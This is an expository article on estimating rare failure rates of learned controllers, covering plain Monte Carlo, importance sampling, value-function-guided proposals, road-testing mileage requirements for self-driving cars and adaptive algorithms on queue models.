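# Estimating rare failures of learned controllers in large and continuous state spaces: how many tests are needed, and what learned guidance does to the estimate

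## What it means to estimate how often a controller fails

A controller is a rule that decides, moment by moment, what a machine does, such as how far a car turns its wheels or when an aircraft climbs. Many controllers are now neural networks that learned their behaviour from data or from trial and error. A good controller may fail once in a million runs, which makes its failure rate hard to measure. Nobody can check every situation it might face, and a tester who just runs it may never see a failure.

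Rare-failure estimation is the branch of simulation and statistics that estimates how often a system fails when failures are rare. Its main method is to deliberately make failures common in simulation, then correct the count for that change. The idea has precursors in 1940s physics. Researchers applied it to small control problems in the mid-2000s, and since 2018 they have used neural networks to steer simulations with too many possible states to list in a table.

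### The pendulum

A small example that recurs in this literature is a pendulum standing on its end. A motor at the pivot has to keep it upright while random twists, or torques, push it about. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, simulate a rod one metre long with a mass of one kilogram. At each step of 0.05 seconds the controller reads the angle and the speed of rotation and applies a torque of at most 2 newton-metres, and chance adds a torque of its own. A run lasts 20 steps, which is one second. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, use the same test and count a run as a failure if the rod tilts more than 45 degrees from the vertical. That happens in about one run in 51,000. The rod can go over to the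 left or to the right, so there are two failure types. (This particular controller is a hand-written formula. It might as well be a network, since the tester never looks inside.)

The usual mathematical description of such a system is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward, a number assigned at each step. The state includes everything about the present that affects the future. For the pendulum, this is the angle, the speed of rotation and the time elapsed. Time is included because a rod with one step left has less opportunity to fall than a rod with fifteen. The action is the motor's torque, and the policy is the controller, the rule for choosing an action in each state.

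A disturbance is a random input from the environment. Here it is the stray torque; in driving it could be another driver's swerve or an error in a sensor reading. A rollout, written τ and also called an "episode" or "trajectory", is one simulated run from start to end. Its number of steps is the horizon T. The tester defines the failure event in advance, so every rollout either fails or does not. The failure probability μ is the chance that a rollout under ordinary conditions fails.

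In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains policies by reward, the value function gives the expected total reward from a state onward. Suppose the reward is 1 at the moment of failure, where the rollout ends, and 0 at every other time. Each rollout then earns a total of either 1 or 0, so the expected total is the probability of failure. The value of a state s is therefore the probability v(s) of eventual failure from s, and μ is the average of v over the starting states. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) describes its failure predictor in this way, as the value function of an adversary that earns 1 for each failure, without discounting. Discounting, the common practice of counting later rewards for less, would make a fall at step 20 count for less than a fall at step 5, and the value would no longer be the probability of failure.

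What this buys is a recursion:

v(s) = 1 if s is a failure,
v(s) = 0 if time has run out without one,
v(s) = the average of v(s′) over the possible next states s′ otherwise.

Reinforcement learning has many methods that use simulated experience to learn a function satisfying a recursion like this, and any of them could be tried as a way to learn where failures occur.

### Counting, and counting with weights

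The obvious procedure is plain Monte Carlo, which means running the policy N times under ordinary conditions and reporting the fraction of rollouts that fail. If F(τ) is 1 for a failed rollout and 0 for a safe one, the estimate is (1/N) Σ F(τᵢ).

Statisticians judge an estimation procedure by its bias and its variance. Bias is the gap between the true value and the average estimate over many repetitions of the experiment. Variance measures how scattered the estimates are, as their average squared distance from their own average. Plain Monte Carlo has no bias, so its estimates average out to the true failure rate, but a single estimate can be far from it. A tester who runs the pendulum 50,000 times should expect about one failure. In more than a third of such experiments, the tester will see none and report a failure rate of zero. Others will give estimates two or three times the true rate.

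Because μ is tiny, even a small error can be large compared with it, so we use the relative error, (estimate − μ)/μ. When Delecki and colleagues repeated the 50,000-rollout experiment ten times, the plain Monte Carlo estimates were off by an average of 81% of the true value, ignoring sign. More rollouts reduce the error, but the number needed for a given relative error grows in proportion to 1/μ.

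Importance sampling changes the conditions instead of adding rollouts. The tester draws from an altered distribution q, the proposal, under which failures are more common, and gives each rollout an importance weight

w(τ) = p(τ) / q(τ),

where p(τ) is the rollout's probability under ordinary conditions. The estimate becomes

(1/N) Σ w(τᵢ) F(τᵢ).

A failure that the proposal makes 500 times more common than usual counts as one five-hundredth of a failure. Two lines show that the average answer is right:

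average of w(τ)F(τ) under q = Σ q(τ) · [p(τ)/q(τ)] · F(τ)
= Σ p(τ) F(τ) = μ.

The sums run over all possible rollouts and become integrals for continuous quantities. The q's cancel only where q is above zero, so the proposal must give some chance to every failing rollout that can occur. It can leave out safe rollouts because they add nothing to either sum. If a proposal only pushes the pendulum to the left, the estimate settles near the frequency of leftward falls, roughly half of μ, and adding rollouts reduces its variation without correcting the error.

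The argument also determines which failure rate μ is. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) applies the same proof to robot tests whose starting situations come from a finite pool of candidates. Its weighted estimate is unbiased for the failure rate over that pool, but the pool may not match the conditions the robot meets in use.

Nothing in the proof says that the estimate will be close to μ in any one experiment. The variance of a single weighted sample is

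Σ p(τ)² F(τ) / q(τ) − μ².

Setting q equal to p gives μ − μ², the variance of a single plain Monte Carlo sample. A good proposal makes the variance much smaller. But because q is in the denominator, if a failing rollout is much rarer under the proposal than under ordinary conditions, its term can dominate the others. Owen (2018) teaches in the lecture course *Monte Carlo* that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy when done well, but can also produce infinite variance.

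The formula also shows what the best possible proposal is:

q*(τ) = p(τ) F(τ) / μ.

This proposal is the ordinary distribution restricted to failures, with their relative probabilities unchanged. Every draw from it fails and carries a weight of exactly μ, so a single rollout gives the right answer and the variance is zero. But defining it requires μ, the quantity being estimated, which is why *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation* (2026) calls it "not useful in practice". It still serves as a target, and much of the research since has developed ways to approach it, for instance one time step at a time using v(s).

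### What the tester has to control

The weight seems hard to compute because it includes p(τ), the probability of an entire simulated run. In a driving simulator, that probability depends on how the tyres, the traffic and a controller with several million parameters behave, and nobody has a formula for it.

Nobody needs one. Following Corso and colleagues in their pendulum paper, fold the policy into the simulator and treat the disturbance as the only thing anyone chooses. Let d(x | s) be the ordinary probability of disturbance x in state s, and let P(s′ | s, x) stand for everything else, the policy's reaction included. The two distributions over rollouts are

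p(τ) = p(s₁) · Π d(xₜ | sₜ) · P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, xₜ),
q(τ) = p(s₁) · Π q(xₜ | sₜ) · P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, xₜ),

with each product running over the steps 1 to T. Both contain the same starting-state term and the same unknown P. Divide one by the other and these cancel, which leaves one ratio per time step:

w(τ) = Π d(xₜ | sₜ) / q(xₜ | sₜ).

In one version of the pendulum, the stray torque takes only five values, and the strongest push in each direction has a probability of 0.016 per step. If the tester raises each of those probabilities to 0.16 and shrinks the other three in proportion, every strong push multiplies the rollout's weight by 0.1 and every mild one by about 1.43. A rollout that falls after five strong pushes and fifteen mild ones then counts as roughly 0.002 of a failure. One that fell after only two strong pushes and eighteen mild ones would count as about 6 failures, nearly 3,000 times as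 much. A single rollout like that can dominate the estimate, and the risk grows with the horizon T because the weight is a product of T factors.

The tester has to be able to feed chosen disturbances into the simulator and compute how probable each one was, both under ordinary conditions and under the proposal. The tester doesn't need to see the simulator's equations or the policy's internals. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) calls a system a black box when its model is unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly, which is generally true of large neural networks. The ordinary probabilities d come from expert judgement or data, and any errors in them carry over to the estimate. For example, if real gusts are twice as strong as the assumed ones, careful weighting will not reveal the error.

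Sometimes the tester controls only part of the randomness. In Uesato and colleagues' setup, the tester chooses the starting condition but not the chance events that follow. The weighted estimate is still unbiased, and its weights need to correct only for how the starting condition was chosen. However, its variance generally can't be reduced to zero, because the same starting condition can lead to failure on one run and success on another.

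### Two jobs for a network

The pendulum's angle and speed are continuous, so even this simple example has infinitely many states, and no table can hold an entry for each. A function approximator can replace the table. It is a formula with adjustable parameters, such as a neural network or a Gaussian process (a statistical method for interpolating between observed points), that takes in a state and returns a number or a distribution. After being fitted to some states, it also gives outputs for the others, though these may be wrong.

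A neural network can predict failure by approximating v(s), or it can generate disturbances, serving as the proposal q(x | s). Delecki and colleagues generate disturbances with two small networks that take the state as input and output the mean and spread of a bell curve, from which the next disturbance is sampled. One of the two algorithms in the pendulum paper by Corso and colleagues combines the two uses. It trains a network to predict failure for each pair of state and disturbance, then uses those predictions to shape the proposal.

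Either way, a mistake by the network need not bias the estimate. The weight uses the probabilities from which the tester actually drew, and those are known exactly even when the network that set them is badly wrong about where failures lie. Uesato and colleagues note that the quality of their predictor affects the method's efficiency but not its correctness, provided the predictor stays away from zero. If a tester instead skipped the weighted rollouts and read μ off the predictor at the starting state, any error in that prediction would carry over to the estimate.

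A poor proposal can be so inefficient that the estimate's variance is too large for its unbiasedness to be of practical use. A predictor that outputs almost zero for some type of failure also comes close to breaking the condition in the proof.

### Finding a failure and measuring how often failures happen

Much of the work on testing controllers aims to find failures rather than estimate how often they happen. The survey by Corso and colleagues separates three tasks: finding any disturbance that makes the system fail (falsification), finding the most likely failure, and estimating the failure probability. Either of the first two can help a developer find bugs, but deciding whether to certify an aircraft system requires the third.

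Finding a failure and estimating μ require different choices of starting conditions. Uesato and colleagues observe that if v were known exactly, the quickest way to find a failure would be to run the policy repeatedly from the single starting condition where v is highest. Those runs can't measure μ because they give no information about other starting conditions. To estimate μ, a tester has to spread rollouts over all the starting conditions from which the policy can fail, including those where failure is less likely but which occur more often.

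Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, show how much the observed collision rate can depend on the testing method. They tested the driving software of a commercial self-driving truck in a simulation where another vehicle cuts into the truck's lane while noise distorts the truck's reading of that vehicle's position. Plain Monte Carlo produced no collisions in 2,000 runs. Adaptive stress testing, which trains a network to inject noise that causes a collision but is otherwise as probable as possible, produced collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs. A second method, which trains a generative model on the least safe runs so far, had a collision rate of 3.1%.

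Both percentages measure how good a search method is at causing crashes, and without weights they cannot be converted into an estimate of how often the truck would crash under the assumed noise. The noise in the first method's collisions was also far less probable than the noise in the second's, with an average log-probability of −2,870 against −1,491. Computing weights afterwards would probably not turn the 94.6% into a good estimate, because Warner and colleagues report that adaptive stress testing tends to settle on one pattern of failure, and a weighted count can only include failures that the proposal has a reasonable chance of producing. The researchers also set the noise model as an upper bound on permitted sensor error and did not fit it to a real sensor, so even a perfect estimate of μ would be the failure rate of a truck whose sensors only just meet the specification.

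## Why exhaustive and random testing run out of samples

Before steering a simulation toward failure, a tester might try the simpler methods of testing every situation or running random tests for long enough. Either can work on a small, unreliable system. Neither works for a good controller in a large state space, because there are too many situations to test exhaustively and failures are too rare to find by random testing. A system can have one of these problems without the other.

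### Too many situations

To test a continuous system exhaustively, the tester first has to make it finite, usually by laying a grid over it. Cutting each of d dimensions into k levels produces k^d cells. Dividing the pendulum's angle and speed into ten levels each produces 100 cells, or 2,000 if the tester also separates the 20 time steps. Delecki and colleagues include a much larger benchmark, a simulated F-16 fighter with a safety system that rolls the wings level and pitches up when it detects that the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Its state has 13 dimensions, so ten levels each produce 10¹³ cells. A computer testing a million cells per second would take 116 days to visit each one once.

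That covers only the states. A random disturbance, described by six numbers, also acts on the aircraft at each of 200 steps. If each number can take ten values, there are a million possible disturbances per step and 10¹²⁰⁰ possible sequences.

Ten levels per dimension is also a coarse grid. Using twenty would multiply the number of F-16 cells by 2¹³, or about 8,000. Testing one point in a cell also leaves the rest of the cell unchecked, which matters if the policy is a neural network, because it may behave differently at nearby points.

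A grid can still be useful for part of a problem. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* describes tests of a simulated four-legged robot, the Go2, walking over bumps and hollows. Four numbers describe each bump: how far ahead it is, how far to the side, its radius and its height. With ten levels for each number, there are 10,000 possible bumps, few enough for a network to score them all. But the simulation can draw a new bump at every step, and an evaluation rollout lasts up to 30 steps, so there are up to 10¹²⁰ possible sequences of bumps.

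### Too few failures

Random testing doesn't have this problem, because the number of rollouts it needs depends on μ and on what the tester wants to know, not on the number of dimensions. The F-16 fails in about one rollout in 15,000 and the pendulum in about one in 51,000, so the tester needs fewer random rollouts to see the aircraft fail, even though its grid is a hundred billion times larger. Finding a failure may well take longer for the F-16, though, because each rollout has ten times as many steps and more physics to compute.

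Suppose the tester only wants to expect one failure. In N independent rollouts the expected number of failures is Nμ, so

N = 1/μ.

This is a weak standard, since more than a third of such tests will see no failure, as with the pendulum's 50,000 rollouts.

A more cautious tester wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one. All N rollouts succeed with probability (1 − μ)^N. Setting that equal to 0.05 and solving for N gives

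N = log(0.05) / log(1 − μ) ≈ 3/μ,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and that of 1 − μ is very close to −μ. The same formula works backwards: N rollouts without a failure rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate above about 3/N. The commercial truck that had no collisions in 2,000 ordinary runs could therefore still crash in 0.15% of them. Uesato and colleagues give at least 1/ε episodes as the requirement for confidence that a failure rate is below ε. Exactly 1/ε clean episodes would give only 63% confidence, and 95% takes three times as many. (For their simulated humanoid, which fell once in 110,000 episodes, that means about 330,000 episodes.)

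Seeing a failure is still a long way from measuring the failure rate. After 3/μ rollouts, the tester will have between one and six failures about nine times in ten, which gives estimates anywhere from a third of μ to twice μ. To find the cost of a proper measurement, start from the variance of a single plain Monte Carlo sample, μ − μ². Averaging N independent samples divides it by N. Taking the square root and dividing by μ gives the typical relative error,

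√[(1 − μ) / (μN)].

Setting this equal to a target ε and solving for N gives

N = (1 − μ) / (μ ε²).

For a 10% error this is close to 100/μ rollouts, so the tester needs about a hundred failures. Halving the error takes four times as many rollouts. Here ε is one standard deviation, so roughly a third of estimates will be off by more than ε.

| What the tester gets | Rollouts | μ = 10⁻⁶ | μ = 10⁻⁹ |
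|---|---|---|---|
| One failure expected | 1/μ | 1 million | 1 billion |
| A 95% chance of at least one failure | about 3/μ | 3 million | 3 billion |
| A typical relative error of 10% | (1 − μ)/(μ ε²) | 100 million | 100 billion |

Corso and colleagues use the last of these figures, 10¹¹ rollouts for a failure probability of 10⁻⁹, to explain why safety-critical systems need something better than plain Monte Carlo. Whether a given number of rollouts is feasible depends on the simulator's speed. At a thousand rollouts per second, 100 million take 28 hours, which is practical, and 100 billion take a little over three years. At one rollout per second, 100 million take about three years and 100 billion take about three thousand years.

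The Go2 robot is a borderline case. Its original policy fails at a rate of 3.58 × 10⁻⁴, so a tester needs about 2,800 ordinary rollouts per failure and 280,000 for a hundred failures. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement* calls ordinary sampling prohibitively expensive at such rates. That seems too strong for this robot, since the researchers ran about 120,000 importance-sampled rollouts for each version of the policy they evaluated, and 280,000 is only 2.3 times as many. The saving is still real. Among 120,000 ordinary rollouts the original policy would fail about 43 times, whereas in the rollouts drawn from the proposal it failed at least 681 times. (Those failures carry unequal weights, so they are worth less than 681 ordinary ones.)

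Random testing also needs more rollouts as the policy improves. Retraining and a change to the rule for switching between two policies reduced the Go2's failure rate to 1.47 × 10⁻⁴. At that rate, finding a hundred failures by random testing would take about 680,000 rollouts.

On physical robots, even failures that aren't very rare can be hard to measure. In the same work, a real robot arm putting a banana on a plate failed in an estimated 11% of attempts. Measuring that rate with a relative error of 10% by plain Monte Carlo would take about 800 attempts, and the researchers made 50. Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, add that real trials take time and money, wear out hardware and carry safety risks.

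### Counting miles on public roads

Road testing is plain Monte Carlo with real cars. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the policy research institute RAND Corporation, calculated how much road testing self-driving cars would need. It treated each mile as a trial and used human drivers as the benchmark, with the 2013 United States rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven.

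By the 3/μ rule, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate is no worse than μ = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, by the version of the formula that allows for failures.

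To measure the death rate to within 20%, again with 95% confidence, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years. Kalra and Paddock calculate this distance from the 96 fatalities needed for that precision. This is close to the hundred failures needed for a typical error of 10%, because a 95% interval extends about two standard deviations, or 20%, to either side.

Proving that the cars are *better* than people can take even longer. If their true death rate were 20% below the human rate, the fleet would need to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference at 95% confidence. If it were 5% below, the fleet would need 215 billion miles, because the required distance is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the gap between the two rates. A developer choosing between two good versions of a policy has the same problem.

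Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not use test-driving alone to show, before release, that their cars were safe enough in terms of deaths and injuries. Ten years later, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi business, has nearly driven the smallest of these distances. It had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025, and *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) put the total at 271 million in September 2026. Kalra and Paddock's imaginary fleet would have needed four and a half years to drive the roughly 100 million miles added between those dates.

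This doesn't overturn their conclusion. Waymo accumulated the miles after release, by operating a taxi service. The 275-million-mile threshold also applies only to a fleet that has had no fatalities and has used one policy throughout. If engineers change the software along the way, the total combines miles from several policies, and the latest may have driven only a small part of them.

More common failures are much easier to measure. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), an independent study covering roughly 50 million Waymo miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate amounts to about 64 crashes, enough for a typical relative error of around 12%. At the 2013 death rate for human drivers, the expected number of deaths over the same distance would be about 0.5. A test of this length can therefore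 measure a controller's crash rate fairly well while providing almost no direct evidence about its rate of fatal crashes.

### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2024) named this problem the "curse of rarity" in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, and much of the driving literature now uses the term. They argue that the difficulty comes from dangerous events being very rare in a space with very many variables. In their view, the shape of the distribution, which engineers had long described as a "long tail" of unusual situations, is irrelevant. Like Kalra and Paddock, they estimate that testing requires hundreds of millions of miles.

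Their main concern is with learning, though. A neural network learns by following a gradient, the direction in which to change its parameters, which it estimates from a batch of examples. Suppose the ordinary examples contribute nothing to the gradient on average and only the dangerous ones carry information. The ordinary examples still add noise. Liu and Feng prove that discarding them leaves the average gradient unchanged and reduces its variance by a factor of at least 10^r, where

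r = −log₁₀(probability of a dangerous event).

If one example in a million is dangerous, r is 6 and the variance falls by a factor of at least a million. The proof also assumes that the squared size of an example's gradient is unrelated to whether the example is dangerous. Liu and Feng think this is roughly true early in training, when the parameters are still close to random.

They describe the variance as growing exponentially with rarity r. Because r is a logarithm, with 10^r equal to one over the probability of a dangerous event, this is the same 1/μ growth as in plain Monte Carlo.

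The theorem does matter for anyone who wants to use a network to find failures. A failure predictor trained on ordinary rollouts will need many failures before it learns much, so training it requires the large number of samples that ruled out random testing. For driving, Liu and Feng report that safe examples often outnumber dangerous ones by more than a million to one, while the usual techniques for unbalanced data can handle ratios of up to about a thousand to one.

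Discarding safe rollouts doesn't help plain Monte Carlo either. They already add zero to the failure count, so the noise comes entirely from how many failures happen to turn up. The sample counts above also don't depend on the number of variables, which Liu and Feng emphasize, although dimension matters again once a network has to learn a proposal.

### Testing where the decisions matter

Exhaustive testing can guarantee performance, which no sampling method can do. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a review of the systems that tell pilots to climb or descend, points out that failure-probability estimates and stress tests give no such guarantees because they don't necessarily cover every scenario. A tester with a complete model of the environment can sometimes get a guarantee without testing the policy in every state.

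The method in *Test Where Decisions Matter* (Pranger, Chockler and colleagues, 2024) needs a Markov decision process with a finite list of states and known transition probabilities. Its actions are the ones the policy chooses between, such as turning or moving forward. The tester knows how the environment responds to each action but has to query the policy to learn which action it takes in a given state.

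For every state s the method computes two numbers. The optimistic estimate is the highest probability of staying safe from s that any policy could achieve, and the pessimistic estimate is the lowest. Before any queries the two may be far apart. The tester then ranks the states by

rank(s) = the largest difference, over pairs of actions a and a′, between e(s, a) and e(s, a′),

where e(s, a) is the best achievable probability of staying safe after taking action a in s. It is the average of the optimistic estimates of the states that may come next.

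One of the test problems is a small grid world where an agent must reach a goal without touching lava, which is surrounded by slippery tiles. If the agent tries to move forward from a slippery tile, it has a 2/9 chance of ending up diagonally ahead to the left. Suppose that diagonal tile is the only one within reach that contains lava. Moving forward then gives the agent at best a 7/9 chance of staying safe, while turning on the spot gives it a chance of 1, because it can stand still afterwards. The state's rank is therefore 1 − 7/9 = 2/9. Far from the lava, the agent can stay safe with a chance of 1 whichever action it takes, so the rank is zero and there is no point in checking which action the policy chooses.

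The tester queries the policy in the highest-ranked states, deletes from the model the actions the policy didn't choose there, and recomputes both estimates. With each round, the optimistic estimate can only fall and the pessimistic one can only rise. Once a state's pessimistic estimate reaches the required level of safety, the policy is certain to meet that level from that state, whatever it does in unqueried states. If the optimistic estimate drops below the required level, the policy is certain to miss it. A mistake in one state also raises the rank of the states leading to it, so the queries work backwards from a hazard until they reach the edge of the unsafe region.

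Pranger and colleagues classified all 196 states of the grid world, 145 as safe and 51 as unsafe, with 33 queries made in ranked order. When they queried states in random order with the same model, they needed to query almost every state. On a drone-navigation problem with 25,517 states, the ranking cut the running time from about 30 minutes to four and a half in the setting with the least wind. In strong wind, they also used it to find faults in policies that other researchers had designed to be safe. At the strongest wind setting, the policy failed to fly the drone safely from 775 states where safe flight was possible.

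The method reduces the number of queries to the policy, but not the size of the model. It computes the estimates by value iteration, which repeatedly applies a recursion like the one for v(s) to every state, with a maximum or minimum over actions. In the grid world, this calculation covers all 196 states, including those where the tester never queries the policy. The largest problem in the paper, an Atari skiing game, has about 2.2 million states. For that game, Pranger and colleagues also grouped similar states into clusters and tested a fifth of each cluster, which reduced the number of tests by up to a factor of five. With clustering, however, the guarantee no longer holds, because the policy can behave unsafely in a state that nobody tested.

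The F-16 grid has 10¹³ cells, about 4.5 million times as many as the skiing game has states. Storing one eight-byte number per cell would take 80 terabytes, not counting transition probabilities. Those probabilities would also be hard to obtain, because a tester can run a black-box simulator but has no table of what follows each action. Even with such a table, the guarantee would cover the gridded model, and would apply to the aircraft only as far as the grid reproduced its motion. Pranger and colleagues leave continuous states and actions to future work, and propose learning a discrete model first.

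A guarantee of this kind may also be too loose to measure a rare failure. Pranger and colleagues stopped once the two estimates were within 0.05 of each other in every state. That is close enough to find where a policy behaves badly, but distinguishing a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ from one of 10⁻⁵ would require a gap thousands of times smaller. If every relevant decision were known, both estimates would equal 1 − v(s), and the tester could obtain μ without running any random rollouts.

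## Steering the simulation toward failure in small state spaces, 2006 to 2008

The ideal proposal draws only failing rollouts, in their natural proportions. A simulator builds each rollout step by step, before anyone can tell whether it will fail, but the tester can still sample from this proposal by choosing each step with the right probabilities. These depend only on the ordinary step probabilities and on v(s), the probability of eventual failure from state s. Between 2006 and 2008, researchers showed how to learn v while the simulation runs, mostly for systems small enough to store v in a table with one entry per state.

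### The rule for a single step

Let p(s′ | s) be the ordinary probability of moving from state s to state s′. The probability of moving to s′ and failing later is p(s′ | s) · v(s′), and the probability of failing at all from s is v(s). Dividing the first by the second gives the fraction of failing rollouts from s that go to s′ next:

q*(s′ | s) = p(s′ | s) · v(s′) / v(s).

These fractions add up to 1, because v(s) is the average of v(s′) over the possible next states. Under this rule, a step that triples the chance of failure becomes three times as likely. The simulation never steps into a state from which failure is impossible, so every rollout ends in failure.

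Each step contributes a factor of p/q* = v(s)/v(s′) to the weight. If a rollout starts in s₁ and fails on reaching sₙ, its weight is

w = [v(s₁)/v(s₂)] · [v(s₂)/v(s₃)] · … · [v(sₙ₋₁)/v(sₙ)] = v(s₁)/v(sₙ) = v(s₁).

Every value in the middle appears once above the line and once below, so only the two ends remain, and v(sₙ) is 1 because sₙ is a failure. If all rollouts start in s₁, then v(s₁) is μ. Each rollout therefore returns exactly μ, however long it is and whatever route it takes. (If the starting state is random, the tester also has to draw it in proportion to its ordinary probability times v.)

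A queue makes a good example. Suppose that the next event is an arrival with probability 0.3 and a departure with probability 0.7. The queue starts with one customer and fails if it reaches 10 before it empties. This is a random walk on the numbers 0 to 10, of a kind that Ridder (2010), in *Asymptotic optimality of the cross-entropy method for Markov chain problems*, solves exactly. The recursion is

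v(x) = 0.3 · v(x + 1) + 0.7 · v(x − 1), with v(0) = 0 and v(10) = 1.

Rearranging it shows that each gap between neighbouring values is 7/3 times the one below, which gives

v(x) = [(7/3)^x − 1] / [(7/3)^10 − 1].

At x = 1 this is about 2.79 × 10⁻⁴, or one failure in about 3,600 walks.

| Position x | v(x) | Chance of stepping up under the rule | Weight of an upward step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000279 | 1 | 0.300 |
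| 2 | 0.000929 | 0.790 | 0.380 |
| 5 | 0.0143 | 0.706 | 0.425 |
| 9 | 0.428 | 0.700 | 0.428 |

The walker always steps up from 1, since a step down would end the walk safely. Multiplying the weights of the nine upward steps from 1 to 10 gives 2.79 × 10⁻⁴. Stepping down from 6 to 5 and back up multiplies the walk's weight by 2.353 and then by 0.425, which leaves it unchanged.

Away from 0, the rule nearly swaps the two ordinary probabilities. Swapping them everywhere would also work well. About 57% of walks would fail, each failing walk would have a weight of (3/7)⁹, and 75 walks would give a typical relative error of 10%. Plain Monte Carlo needs about 359,000 walks for the same error. A proposal can therefore be useful without being exact, at least when there is only one direction in which to push the walk.

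### The circularity

Like the ideal proposal for whole rollouts, the rule depends on μ, the quantity being estimated, because it needs v at every state and μ is one of those values. Ridder and *Importance sampling of unbounded random stopping times* (2026) both point out that a tester therefore can't sample from the rule directly.

The way out is to put an approximation v̂ in place of v and rescale so that the probabilities still add up to 1:

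q(s′ | s) = p(s′ | s) · v̂(s′) / Σ p(s″ | s) · v̂(s″).

The sum is over all possible next states s″. The weighted estimate is unbiased as long as v̂ is positive wherever failure is still possible, but errors in v̂ make the weights vary.

Some systems have enough structure that we can choose a v̂ before running any simulation. *Path-ZVA* (Reijsbergen, de Boer and colleagues, 2018) studies machines whose components rarely break down and are quickly repaired. It computes v̂ from the paths to system failure with the fewest rare transitions, and usually has to search only a small part of the state space to find them. The method works well for machines that are reliable because their components rarely fail, but less well for machines that rely on many spares.

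Without such structure, the tester has to learn v̂ from simulation. Baggerly, Cox and colleagues did this for particles travelling through a material in *Adaptive importance sampling on discrete Markov chains* (1999). Their algorithm runs a batch of simulations from every state, estimates v from the weighted results, builds a new proposal from the estimates and repeats. They proved that the estimates converge exponentially to v. But each round needs many complete rollouts, and if the first proposal is poor, the first batch may contain no failures to learn from.

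### Learning v and the proposal together

In 2006 Ahamed, Borkar and Juneja, in *Adaptive Importance Sampling Technique for Markov Chains Using Stochastic Approximation*, did away with the batches. Their algorithm keeps one table for v and another for the proposal q, and changes both after every single transition. When the simulation moves from s to s′, it first updates v:

v(s) ← (1 − a) · v(s) + a · w · v(s′), where w = p(s′ | s) / q(s′ | s).

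It then updates the proposal, using the new v(s):

q(s′ | s) ← the larger of p(s′ | s) · v(s′) / v(s) and δ,

and rescales the probabilities of all moves out of s so that they add up to 1. The step size a sets how far each observation moves the old value. The floor δ is a small positive number that stops any move from becoming so rare under the proposal that its weight explodes. In failure states v stays at 1, and in safe end states it stays at 0. After reaching either, the simulation restarts.

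In the queue example, every unknown v starts at 0.1, q starts equal to the ordinary probabilities, and a = 0.5. If the walker steps up from 9 to 10, the weight is 1, so v(9) becomes 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.55. The new probability of stepping up from 9 is 0.3 × 1/0.55 ≈ 0.545 before rescaling and 0.438 after. One observed failure has moved it just over a third of the way from 0.3 to the correct 0.700. The estimate of v(9) is still above the true value of 0.428, but later steps down from 9 will lower it.

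The proposal is wrong for most of this process, yet v converges to the right values anyway. The average of w · v(s′) under q is

Σ q(s′ | s) · [p(s′ | s) / q(s′ | s)] · v(s′) = Σ p(s′ | s) · v(s′),

which doesn't contain q. Whatever the current proposal, the update pulls v(s) toward the same target. The update also uses one ratio at a time, while the weight of a whole rollout is a product of many. Glynn (1994), in *Importance Sampling for Markov Chains*, showed that the variance of such products typically grows at least exponentially with the length of the simulation. And as v and q approach their correct values, w · v(s′) comes out close to v(s) wherever the next step leads, so the noise in the updates dies away.

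Ahamed and colleagues proved convergence for a finite set of states under two conditions on the step sizes aₙ:

Σ aₙ = ∞ and Σ aₙ² < ∞.

The first lets the updates move far enough to correct any starting guess, and the second makes the noise average out. Every state must also keep being visited, which the restarts ensure. With probability 1, v then converges to the true failure probabilities and q to the zero-variance rule, except for moves to which the rule would give a probability below δ. The proof relies on the average update being a contraction, meaning that applying it to two different tables shrinks the largest gap between them, measured in suitable units, by a fixed factor.

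If a stays constant, the mean squared error eventually settles at a level proportional to a. This guarantee is of little use for a rare failure, because an error of that size could be far larger than μ. Ahamed and colleagues concede this and rely on experiments in which the method did much better than the bound.

### What the queue experiments found

The main test was a pair of queues in which customers leaving the first join the second. Failure means that the total number of customers reaches a threshold before the system empties. This network is difficult for proposals that change the probabilities in the same way in every state. With a threshold of 12, μ is 1.47 × 10⁻¹¹, and the new method estimated it in half a second on a 2 GHz Pentium. When started from the ordinary probabilities, as the new method was, the batch method and the cross-entropy method (which fits a proposal to the failures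 seen so far) had no usable estimate after two hours. With a threshold of 150, the new method took about ten minutes to estimate a probability of 2.19 × 10⁻¹⁵⁹.

The comparison somewhat favors the batch method. When the two competing methods started from a proposal that already overloaded the queues, the batch method was faster at thresholds of 12 and 50 but slower at 100 and 150. Ahamed and colleagues also tested only basic versions of the competing methods, and they say that refinements of the cross-entropy method had handled networks with over a million states.

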